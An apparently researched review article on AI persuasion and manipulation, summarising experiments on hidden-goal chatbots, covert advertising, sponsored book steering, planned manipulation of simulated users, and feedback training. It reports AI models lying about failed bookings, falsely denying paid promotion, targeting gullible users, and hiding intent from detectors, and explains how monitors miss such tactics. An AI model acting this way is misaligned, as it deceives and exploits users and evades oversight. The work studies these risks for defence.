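The researchers used a second language model to look for these cues in Gemini's replies from the policy experiments. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when given only the hidden goal. The table compares these rates with what participants did, using percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

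| Policy experiments | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Strengthened their opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The second row covers people who started neutral or on the side Gemini argued for, and the third covers people who started on the other side. Gemini changed opinions more than the cards did and got more people to sign. But the version that used far more cues did not do significantly better on any of the four outcomes.

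The two versions of Gemini differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons across the three subjects, and the version told to use cues was more effective in those 3 comparisons. The largest difference was in health, where 55 percent of people switched to the supplement this version favoured, compared with 41 percent for the version with only the hidden goal.

However, the second version did unusually badly in health, where it strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and they rated the version with cues somewhat better on both counts. The instruction to use cues may simply have made the conversation livelier, but it is hard to tell because nobody counted the cues in the health experiments.

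Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so averages across the three countries may not describe any of them well.

Sabour and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot given a hidden aim and a list of manipulation strategies was barely better at steering people than one given only the hidden aim. The two studies used different models and quite different tasks, so the result is unlikely to be specific to either study's setup.

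Participants in the policy experiments gave little sign of noticing the hidden goal. On a five-point scale for providing a "balanced and objective perspective", they gave an average of 3.7 to the version with only a hidden goal and 3.5 to the version also told to use cues. The lower score suggests that the cues made Gemini seem slightly less fair. Participants also leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision, which wasn't true of either version.

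### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position, or to act on it, when it had appealed to fear or guilt. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when it had disparaged another group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them.

The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran. If they tested five cues against four outcomes, for example, about one of the 20 correlations would look significant by chance even if no cue had any effect. It's also unclear whether the cues affected how people responded or the other way round. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

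The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, so accounts based on the original version of the paper may be wrong.

One explanation for the overall pattern is that blunt, familiar tactics put people on their guard. In the Utah phishing experiment, most participants who mentioned urgency said it would make them less likely to click. If a guilt trip wins over some people and annoys others, using more guilt trips could leave the average unchanged. That would be encouraging, because it would mean that people do use their persuasion knowledge in conversation.

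Another explanation is that these eight cues contribute little to persuasion. When Gemini had only a hidden goal, more than nine in ten of its policy replies contained none of them, yet it was about as persuasive as the other version. Something else in those replies must have changed people's minds, perhaps honest argument or a kind of steering the list leaves out.

### Advertisements inside the answer

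Advertising is a good test of whether people notice steering, because researchers know which product the chatbot is promoting. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. The system identified the topic of the conversation, built a profile of the user from what they typed, and picked a relevant product. It then prompted the model to mention the product naturally in its reply.

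The 179 participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, without knowing that the study was about advertising. One group's chatbot had no advertisements, another's had hidden advertisements, and a third's had advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

In the groups shown advertisements, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the links for references. That may be why people who used GPT-4o with hidden advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than people who used it without any did.

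About half of the people who were shown the "Sponsored" link with their answers didn't notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Some participants asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Asking a chatbot whether it is selling something isn't a reliable way to find out, because a dishonest one can falsely deny it.

The study is limited because each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users and the researchers measured impressions rather than purchases. A more prominent label might have worked better. But the chatbot advertised products about eight times in an average conversation, so the advertising could be harder to notice in a commercial chatbot that did it less often.

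### Shoppers and sponsored books

A much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), measured what people chose. It asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked.

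The researchers randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so a shopper who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they asked shoppers whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A shopper's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

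| How the shopper chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large one. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the five models.

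The low detection scores came mainly from people who noticed nothing. Only 22.3 percent of the shoppers whose chatbot openly promoted books reported any bias, but those who did identified the favoured books with 80 percent accuracy. People could identify the steering quite well once they suspected it, as Campbell and Kirmani's work on shoppers would predict.

At least some of the shoppers must have been steered without noticing. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with only showing those books first. Even if every shopper who noticed the bias had given in to it, they would account for only 22 of those points.

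Shoppers who noticed the steering didn't always resist it, either. In the fourth group, the researchers warned shoppers beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and marked those books "Sponsored". More than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart.

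Orchinik and Rand's warning about political chatbots worked much better, perhaps because people learned from it that the model might present only one side. Shoppers can learn from a "Sponsored" label which book someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot may be unfair to the others. Some of the shopping chatbots even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The shoppers had little to lose. The books came from lists of readers' favourites and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so a sponsored book was probably about as good as the others. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had dealt with a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. Once people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping them fell by about five percentage points in the persuasive chatbot groups and by one point among those who had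 used the search page. People might be much more careful when choosing a pension, or notice the bias more often if they used the same shopping chatbot every week.

### Steering by underselling the rest

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques the chatbots used and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. The chatbots lavishly praised almost all the sponsored books and few of the others. But the strongest predictor of a shopper choosing a sponsored book was how much more the chatbot hedged about the other books, for example by adding warnings or reservations. The second strongest was describing those other books briefly and flatly, and the third was tailoring the sponsored book's description to the shopper.

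The researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbots used, so these findings are also only correlations. Praise may have mattered too, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were few sponsored books without praise to compare against.

The two strongest predictors are both tactics that people used before chatbots existed. For example, a shop assistant who wants to sell the expensive coat may say that the cheaper one is "fine, if you don't mind the lining". Neither tactic is on Google DeepMind's list of cues, which supports the explanation that the list misses some of what changes people's minds.

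Underselling is also hard to recognise. The chatbot could give the teacher three enthusiastic paragraphs about the risky fund and then say that the steady one is "reliable, though some investors find the returns disappointing". That sentence is reasonable and probably true. To spot the steering, she would have to notice that the chatbot had raised doubts about only one fund, and think of what it had left out. People could at least have looked up the false claims in the political experiments, though they mostly failed to notice those too.

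In the shopping results, chatbots that hid their intent sold fewer sponsored books than those that persuaded bluntly, which doesn't fit well with the idea that blunt persuasion puts people on their guard. To hide their intent, the models gave up some of what had been working. They personalised less and described the other books much more fully. Blunt persuasion had led people to choose more sponsored books than a chatbot that only showed those books first, and concealment removed about 60 percent of that gain. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a seller can't always have both the strongest effect and the lowest risk of discovery.

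### A manipulator that plans ahead

In another experiment, subtlety made manipulation more effective, though the targets were simulated users. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) used language models to play both the assistant and the user. The simulated users faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to report misconduct at work, and each began by saying what they were inclined to do. The researchers told some of the assistants to steer users towards a choice that went against the users' own goals.

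Some of these malicious assistants could write a plan before speaking. They often began by agreeing with the user, then stressed the risks of what the user wanted, and only gradually introduced the alternative. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user directly, and the user usually rejected their suggestion.

| How often simulated users accepted the bad advice | Without a plan | With a plan |
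|---|---|---|
| After one recommendation | 2.1% | 14.7% |
| After a reply and a second recommendation | 5.6% | 35.8% |

Planning also made the manipulation harder to detect. A model that rated the conversations for manipulation gave the planned ones lower scores in all eight decisions.

The tactics were familiar. In one conversation, a user wanted to report misconduct at work. The assistant first complimented his father's integrity, then warned that reporting might leave the user in a dead-end job or out of work. Finally, it reassured him that its more cautious approach would protect his career and keep his dog fed. The flattery, fear and reassurance are easy to identify in the transcript, but their order made each seem like a response to the user's own worries.

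The results may not apply to people. The simulated users were language models acting out short personality descriptions, with no job or savings to lose. Models are also trained to be agreeable, so a simulated user may accept a tactful suggestion more easily than a person would. Pi and colleagues, who did the work for a hackathon, acknowledge that simulation doesn't fully capture how people think or feel. They used it partly because manipulating real people raises ethical problems.

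Google DeepMind's study gives another reason for caution, because Gemini used cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. When told to use cues, it did so in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants and 30.3 percent of its replies to real ones. When given only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3 percent and 8.8 percent of replies, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

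Subtlety helped the planning assistants but hurt the booksellers. One possible reason is that the planning assistants were arguing against what the simulated users had already said they wanted, so doing it openly gave the users something to reject. The shoppers had come to choose a book and had no reason to object to an enthusiastic recommendation. If that is right, people may notice pressure to give up something they want more quickly than they notice help that favours one option while they are still deciding. No experiment has tested this directly.

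### What a count of cues can't show

Developers could use software to look for manipulation that people miss, but the software has trouble even with tactics it has definitions for. The model that checked Gemini's replies agreed with experts about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with two human reviewers only 57 percent of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases.

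The human reviewers may not be a reliable standard either. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the checking model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with non-experts was slightly below 0. So there is often no settled answer about whether a sentence is an appeal to fear or a fair warning.

Pi and colleagues had to choose between missing more manipulation and wrongly flagging more honest assistants. When their detector gave a yes or no answer, it missed 73 percent of the malicious assistants and wrongly flagged 15 of 6,520 conversations with honest ones. When it gave a score out of ten and the researchers set a low threshold for flagging, it missed 20 percent but wrongly flagged 129 of the honest conversations. They picked the threshold that worked best on these same conversations, so the detector would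 probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

If manipulation were rare, even a 2 percent false alarm rate would make most alarms false. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is manipulative and the detector checks 100,000. It would catch 80 of the 100 manipulative conversations but also flag about 2,000 that were not manipulative, so about 96 percent of its alarms would be false.

Better definitions and more training might reduce these errors, but a checker that counts known cues would still miss tactics that aren't on its list. It would have given a low score to a chatbot that undersold the steady fund, since underselling isn't one of the eight cues. Researchers could add underselling now that the book experiment has drawn attention to it, but they couldn't add a tactic that none of them has described. A model that relied on such a tactic could change many people's minds and still have a cue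 count of zero.

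## Can AI find manipulation tactics that people have never used?

Software that looks for known cues will miss a tactic that nobody has described, but this matters only if such tactics exist and AI can find them. Reward training might find them, because it makes any behaviour that scores well more common, whether or not a person has ever tried it or could explain why it works. So far, though, experiments on conversation and simple games have mostly produced known tactics with unusual timing or unusually well-chosen victims.

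### How rewards can lead away from human examples

Reward training is a kind of search that takes many rounds. Suppose an odd sequence of questions appears in one conversation in 10,000, and each round of training doubles its frequency because the sequence works. After 13 rounds, it would appear in about 82 percent of conversations.

A model can't learn from a reply that it never produces, which limits how far a single round of training can change it. But each round starts where the last one ended, so a reply that the original model would almost never write may be only a small change from one that the tenth version writes often. Dog breeders turned wolves into dachshunds in a similar way, through small changes over many generations. A quantilizer can't build up changes like this, because it chooses only once, from what people already do.

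Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty for straying from an imitator, a version of the model that has only learned to predict text. For one reply, the penalty is

Σ *P*(reply) × ln(*P*(reply) / *B*(reply))

where *P* is the probability that the trained model gives a reply, *B* is the probability that the imitator gives it, and the sum covers every possible reply. If the trained model always gives a reply that the imitator would give one time in 100, the penalty is ln 100, or 4.6. A reply that the imitator would never give has an infinite penalty, so the rule seems to forbid anything inhuman.

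### Why the penalty may fail

Cohen and colleagues argue that the rule is weaker than it looks, because a careful imitator rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. When a situation is unlike any of its examples, they don't clearly show what a person would do, so the imitator gives some probability to things that no person would do. Reward training can then make one of those things common.

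Simple behaviour is the main risk, because a careful predictor favours simple explanations. One simple theory is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, then do whatever gets the highest score. The human examples can't rule out this theory, because the event isn't in them. An ideal predictor therefore has to give it a small probability, and a trained model that behaves as the theory describes is penalised only once, for the switch, however long it continues.

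More human examples would help little, because they would rule out only switches triggered by events that have already happened, and there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite having enormous amounts of data.

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained a language model to play a teacher, scoring it higher the more positive the student's replies sounded. An untrained copy of the model played the student. They set a budget, rather than a penalty, for how far the teacher could stray from the imitator over the whole conversation. A budget of 10 lets a model do every time something the imitator would do only once in about 22,000 conversations.

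With a budget of 20, the model learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used much of the budget, but later ones used very little. With a budget of 10, the model fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the model with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of comparisons.

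Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Training had probably taken the model outside the range of its human examples without breaking a limit meant to prevent that. However, silence is hardly a new tactic, and no person was manipulated, though another language model may have been.

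The mathematical result describes an ideal predictor that no computer could run, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. Applying the result to manipulation is a further inference. A chatbot that has talked to the retired teacher every day for a year probably has few human examples of such a conversation to go by, so the penalty should be weakest there.

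Their proposed remedy is an imitator that considers several plausible theories of what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability any theory assigns it. When the theories disagree, it asks a person for help. The penalty would then rule out actions that people never take. Nobody yet knows how to build this for a chatbot, and it wouldn't prevent flattery or fraud, because people often use both.

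### Behaving well with 98 percent of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users. Nobody told it to manipulate anyone, and before training it behaved well in nearly all conversations. Within a few rounds, it had learned to do the following:

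| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take heroin again | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a restaurant or a trip, but the booking system fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or suggest not booking |
| A user is unsure about a harmful choice, such as skipping vital medication | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

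At first, the model could win every simulated user's approval by such means. That is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated that part of the experiment with only 2 percent of users susceptible, and gave the model notes on each user's history and character. It learned to behave badly with the 2 percent and properly with everyone else.

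In one pair of conversations, a chef called Mateo says he shouts at his staff and snaps at his wife, and wants to stop. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises his courage and offers to help him find the causes of his anger. When the notes describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

A bad friend could have given Mateo the second answer, and swindlers have always looked for easy victims. The tactic was hard to detect because the chatbot behaved well with almost everyone else. Someone who checked 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

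The notes made the targeting easier, but the model could target users without them. In further experiments, where half of the users were susceptible, it could identify those users from small differences in their first messages or from how they replied to it, though sometimes less reliably.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot learned from them. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. When the booking system failed for a user considering a film festival, the chatbot agreed that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

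That reply may contain no false statements, and the user would probably take it as considerate advice. If a filter removes only the manipulation it can recognise, the rest can still earn rewards, just as milder flattery remains when users object to gushing praise. Teaching the filter to recognise more tactics could therefore push a model towards ones that nobody has listed.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

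The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of, so the results show what a model learns if some people reward bad behaviour, but not how many people do. The method also found good replies by chance, which may be why everything the model learned was so familiar. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation. But when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase noticeably.

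### Practising on an imitation of people

An older experiment tested real people, using simple games with hardly any words. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a network to predict the moves of people playing normally. They then trained a second network to steer the first towards a chosen result. Finally, they had new people play against the second network.

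The researchers trained the imitation of human players first because the second network needed far more practice than people, who get bored and have to be paid, could give it. Imitating people accurately may make an AI safer if imitation is all it does, but here the imitation was also used to train another system.

| Game | What the second network controlled | Result with people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
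| Choosing between two squares | Which choices earned a reward | 70% of choices were the target square | 50% if players chose both equally |
| Pressing a key at the right signal | The order of the signals | 11.7 mistakes | 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | The partner earned significantly more | A partner who repaid at random |

In the squares game, 157 people repeatedly chose the left or right square and saw a smiling or sad face. The network's goal was to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It placed the target square's rewards when the player was likely to choose that square. It placed the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player missed many of them.

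Both squares offered the same number of rewards, so a player who relied on experience would reach the wrong conclusion about them without seeing anything false. A shop assistant who plays down the merits of the cheaper coat does something similar, though she can hardly work out what her customer will look at next.

The network's strategy depended on a good imitation of people. The researchers trained another version against a simple textbook model of how people learn from rewards. In simulations against the imitation of real players, that version got 58 percent of choices onto the target square, compared with 76 percent for the version trained on that imitation.

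The key-pressing game had 350 signals. Players had to press the space bar for nine out of ten, such as an orange circle, and hold back for the rest, such as a blue triangle. The network could change only the order of the signals, and it had no information about how each player was doing. It relied on people's general tendency to slip towards the end, so it put more of the triangles there, and the 139 players made about 23 percent more mistakes.

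The investment game looks most like a fraud. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest with a partner. The invested amount tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. One version of the network played as the partner against 209 people, with the goal of earning as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, sometimes returning 75 percent even when the player had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

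Investment swindlers do much the same when they let a victim withdraw a small profit before asking for her savings. The network arrived at this old confidence trick without a swindler to copy. It had practised only on simulated investors, based on data from real investors whose partners had repaid at random. That suggests search may often rediscover human tactics, because it finds weaknesses that swindlers found long ago. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the networks' strategies as something like a generalised form of known biases, though they leave the exact connection to future research.

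A second version played 155 people and tried to make both sides' earnings as equal as possible. It reduced the gap between them, so the method can be used to help people as well as exploit them.

Conversation resembles these games in some ways. Each message can slightly reward or disappoint the person, and a chatbot can choose the next one after seeing how the person responded to the last. If it replies warmly when someone mentions one fund and dully when she mentions the other, she might come to prefer the first without any single reply seeming odd.

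The game differs greatly from the teacher's conversation with a chatbot, however. Players had only a few possible moves, had no reason to care which square was better, and earned a cent for each smiling face. The teacher already has opinions about her savings, and she can ask what a message means, talk to her daughter, or close the app. The network also controlled everything the players learned about the squares, whereas a chatbot is only one of many influences on a person.

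A language model would also need a much better imitation of people than these games required. In the squares game, real people were led 70 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the imitation. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that search can push an imitation into situations it has no data about, where its predictions may be poor. A system that practised persuasion on simulated people could therefore learn tricks that work only on simulations. The simulated users in other manipulation studies do behave differently from real ones. But such errors would protect people only until someone collected better data.

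### Influence that looks like noise

The clearest example of influence with no human precedent is altering images to fool image recognition software. Tiny changes to the pixels in a photograph of an elephant can make the software mistake it for a clock, while a person might take the changes for poor image quality. Researchers find these changes by searching for whatever moves the software towards the wrong answer.

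*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such changes also affect people. In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same picture, with no time limit. For example, they might see two copies of a picture of an omelette and choose which looked more like a cat. In the mildest version, no pixel's brightness changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

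People chose the copy of a picture that the researchers had altered to seem more cat-like 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The effect on people was reliable and grew with larger changes, but it was very small.

The effect appeared only because people had no better reason to choose either copy. When they had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks can depend on which answers an experiment offers, which is another reason for caution about this kind of research. For example, people may call a picture with an orange curve a volcano because none of the other answers suits it better.

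Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person can still be dependable across a population. If a million people each made a choice as evenly balanced as the one in the experiment, a shift from 50 to 52 percent would change about 20,000 choices. But the researchers don't know whether the same method, which can make a picture look slightly more like a cat, could make a politician look more trustworthy.

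Unlike everything else described here, the pictures use no tactic that a person could name, even after studying one for an hour. Nobody has shown that text can work this way. Words already mean something to the reader, so a manipulator has more ways to use them, but the reader can also find more to object to.

### What people mean by superhuman persuasion

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Whether he was right depends on what "superhuman" means.

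If it means beating skilled people under the same rules, AI has already done so in typed conversations about British policy. Hackenburg (2026) uses the phrase in this sense in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, for a talk about AI's contests with expert humans. No experiment has come close to showing the stronger sense, that AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything. The AI in those contests moved people by about 14 points out of 100, and most of the effect was gone within months.

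The strongest argument that AI will go much further is based on trust rather than a secret trick. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that such AIs could be this persuasive because people will have good reasons to trust them. In its main example, an AI has given a politician a lot of good advice. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, so she has learned to listen. Then the AI tells her that her longtime adviser is working against her. A report and some letters from voters seem to confirm this, but the same AI supplied them, along with a weak case for the other side.

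The essay answers the objection that people are stubborn by arguing that stubbornness depends on incentives. If the AI is usually right, a politician who checks everything will fall behind rivals who don't. The essay also doubts that the truth will come out, because the AI would summarise the news for the politician and could present any critic unfairly. It concedes that even such an AI couldn't make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

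The argument has some experimental support. In Jones and colleagues' study, people who never saw the right answers couldn't learn which chatbot to trust. But the essay assumes an AI that is better than people at all work done on a computer and is determined to deceive them, so it is a warning about a possible future, and little of it applies to current chatbots. Its central tactic is also old, since courtiers have long used earned trust to ruin their rivals.

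Another forum essay, *slightly super persuasion will do*, argues that AI wouldn't need extraordinary abilities, since some dictators gained enormous power with only human ones. An AI could also support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who succeeded. One commenter adds that a system able to simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation first. Dezfouli and colleagues' second network did roughly this with moves in a game.

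The same discussion contains two of the better objections. One is that persuasion mattered so much to human survival that evolution has probably already made people very good at it, so AI has less room to improve on them than it does in mathematics. The other, which the essay credits to a friend of its author, is that society reacts. A flaw in a computer program remains until someone fixes it, whereas people notice when strange things happen and change how they behave. This second objection is weakest against tactics that people don't notice as strange.

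Some predictions use the word "persuasion" too broadly. A contributor to *my brush with superhuman persuasion* thinks AI will obviously become vastly superhuman at it because AI can discover people's secrets and fears and work out what will make them give in. If the AI does this by threatening to reveal secrets, that is blackmail, which El-Sayed and colleagues would class as coercion. Such threats could be very dangerous, but their success wouldn't show that people had become easy to persuade.

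People who expect a limit to AI's persuasive power usually think it will come from the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote after their 2025 experiments that influential theories of communication imply hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. They thought limited attention might matter even more, because long conversations were the most persuasive and few people may want to have such conversations about policy with a chatbot in their free time.

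Prior beliefs and distrust should also limit manipulation. Mercier's work suggests that people reject most claims that clash with what they already believe, and Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half. But a chatbot can avoid some of these obstacles. Users come to it for advice, so they attend to what it says, and it can recommend a fund or a book they have no firm opinion about.

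The measured limits of AI persuasion have also depended on the format. Bocconi University describes a study in which small models could already match people at writing a single political message, so bigger models had little room to improve. It adds that conversation or repeated contact might change this. The contests over British policy then showed that AI can beat experts in conversation, so the limit for one message was a poor guide to the limit for a dialogue.

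Nobody can yet calculate how persuasive an AI could become. Wojtowicz, in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, says there is no complete theory of why people find it so hard to persuade others. Sceptics are probably right that there are limits to what a single conversation can make someone believe or do. They have less reason to be confident that such limits hold over years of mostly good advice, which no experiment has tested.

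AI might also change people's minds without anyone intending it, a possibility raised in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained comes close to an example, because they rewarded it for gaining approval and it learned to manipulate.

### How anyone could detect a new tactic

Nobody knows what a new manipulation tactic will look like, but to work, it must still change what people do. So researchers could randomly assign similar people to different versions of a chatbot and compare their choices. If one group chooses a risky fund more often, something in its version caused the difference, even if nobody can find it in the transcripts. Such a test would detect the manipulation in Dezfouli and colleagues' squares game, although each smiling face in the game looked innocent.

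The test needs enough people. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

people, where *p* and *q* are the shares in the two groups who make a particular choice. The table applies this to effects like those in the experiments, assuming that each person makes one choice.

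| Effect | Without the tactic | With the tactic | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as in the squares game | 50% | 70% | About 90 |
| As small as in the mildest pictures | 50% | 52% | About 9,800 |
| Large, but only on 2% of users, testing everyone | 25% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| The same, testing only the susceptible users | 25% | 75% | About 12 |

Large effects are easy to find, and a company with millions of users could find small ones too. Manipulation that targets only some users is harder to detect, because an average across all users hides it. In the invented example in the last two rows, a harmful choice becomes three times as common among susceptible users, but the overall figure rises by only one point. Testers would do better to look separately at groups such as people who are lonely, ill or in debt. They would have to guess which groups matter, since a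 model might choose its targets by a detail the testers hadn't considered.

A change in people's choices doesn't prove manipulation, because good advice changes choices too. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment avoided this problem by choosing the promoted books at random, so a strong preference for them had to come from the promotion. The same method would work for savings funds or news sources if the testers could control what the chatbot promoted.

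This approach works less well when nobody has given the chatbot a hidden aim. A model that has learned to win approval could affect choices the testers never thought to measure, such as whether the teacher phones her sister. Testers could compare versions of the model before and after each round of reward training on a wide range of decisions, and ask people weeks later whether they regretted what they did. Regret is an imperfect measure, though, because people who never discover that the advice was bad won't regret following it.

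After detecting a change, researchers can look for its cause. Dezfouli and colleagues worked out their network's strategy by running it against the imitation and seeing when the network gave rewards. With a chatbot, researchers could remove or reorder parts of its messages and measure the choices again. That would be slow, because a conversation can vary in far more ways than a game with two squares, and the model may have changed again by the time they finish.

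## What protects people who fail to recognise manipulation?

A message can't manipulate someone who never opens it. Nearly every experiment on AI persuasion lacked this crude protection because the participants had agreed to read or talk. Outside studies, people ignore most of what strangers send them, which may be why chatbots that out-argue champion debaters have had so little visible effect on elections.

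### The missing effect on elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending. If the advertisements had won many people over, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

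Covert foreign campaigns don't seem to do much better. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on such operations, which described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Two months before the election, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. An earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which Simon co-wrote, attributes AI's small role in past elections to crowded media and the general difficulty of mass persuasion. It also argues that politicians' own willingness to lie matters much more than AI. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on reading little political news,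 however much of it AI writes.

The midterm result is weaker evidence than it looks. An advertisement made with AI is still a fixed message, and Simon cites an experiment in which conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than fixed messages. A party can also lose even if its advertisements helped. And if polls can be wrong by four points for other reasons, they can't be used to detect a half-point effect.

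Campaigns' use of chatbots to text voters is a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for one candidate, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, and for Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots.

| Who sent the texts | Texts | Conversations | Share that led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |

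CBS News also describes an experiment with American voters before the 2024 election, in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a hundred-point scale. If Vector's conversations worked equally well, the average effect on everyone who got a text would be 1.2 percent of 4 points, or about 0.05 points, which is too small for any poll to detect. So a chatbot can persuade the people who talk to it and still make no visible difference to an election.

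The same figures are less reassuring about the people who do reply. Vector says that 10 to 20 percent of them keep talking for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes this figure to the campaign with the 1.7 percent response rate, but it comes from Vector, which has a service to sell. If the figure is right, several thousand voters each spent at least an hour talking to a chatbot. Few canvassers could hope for that much of a voter's time.

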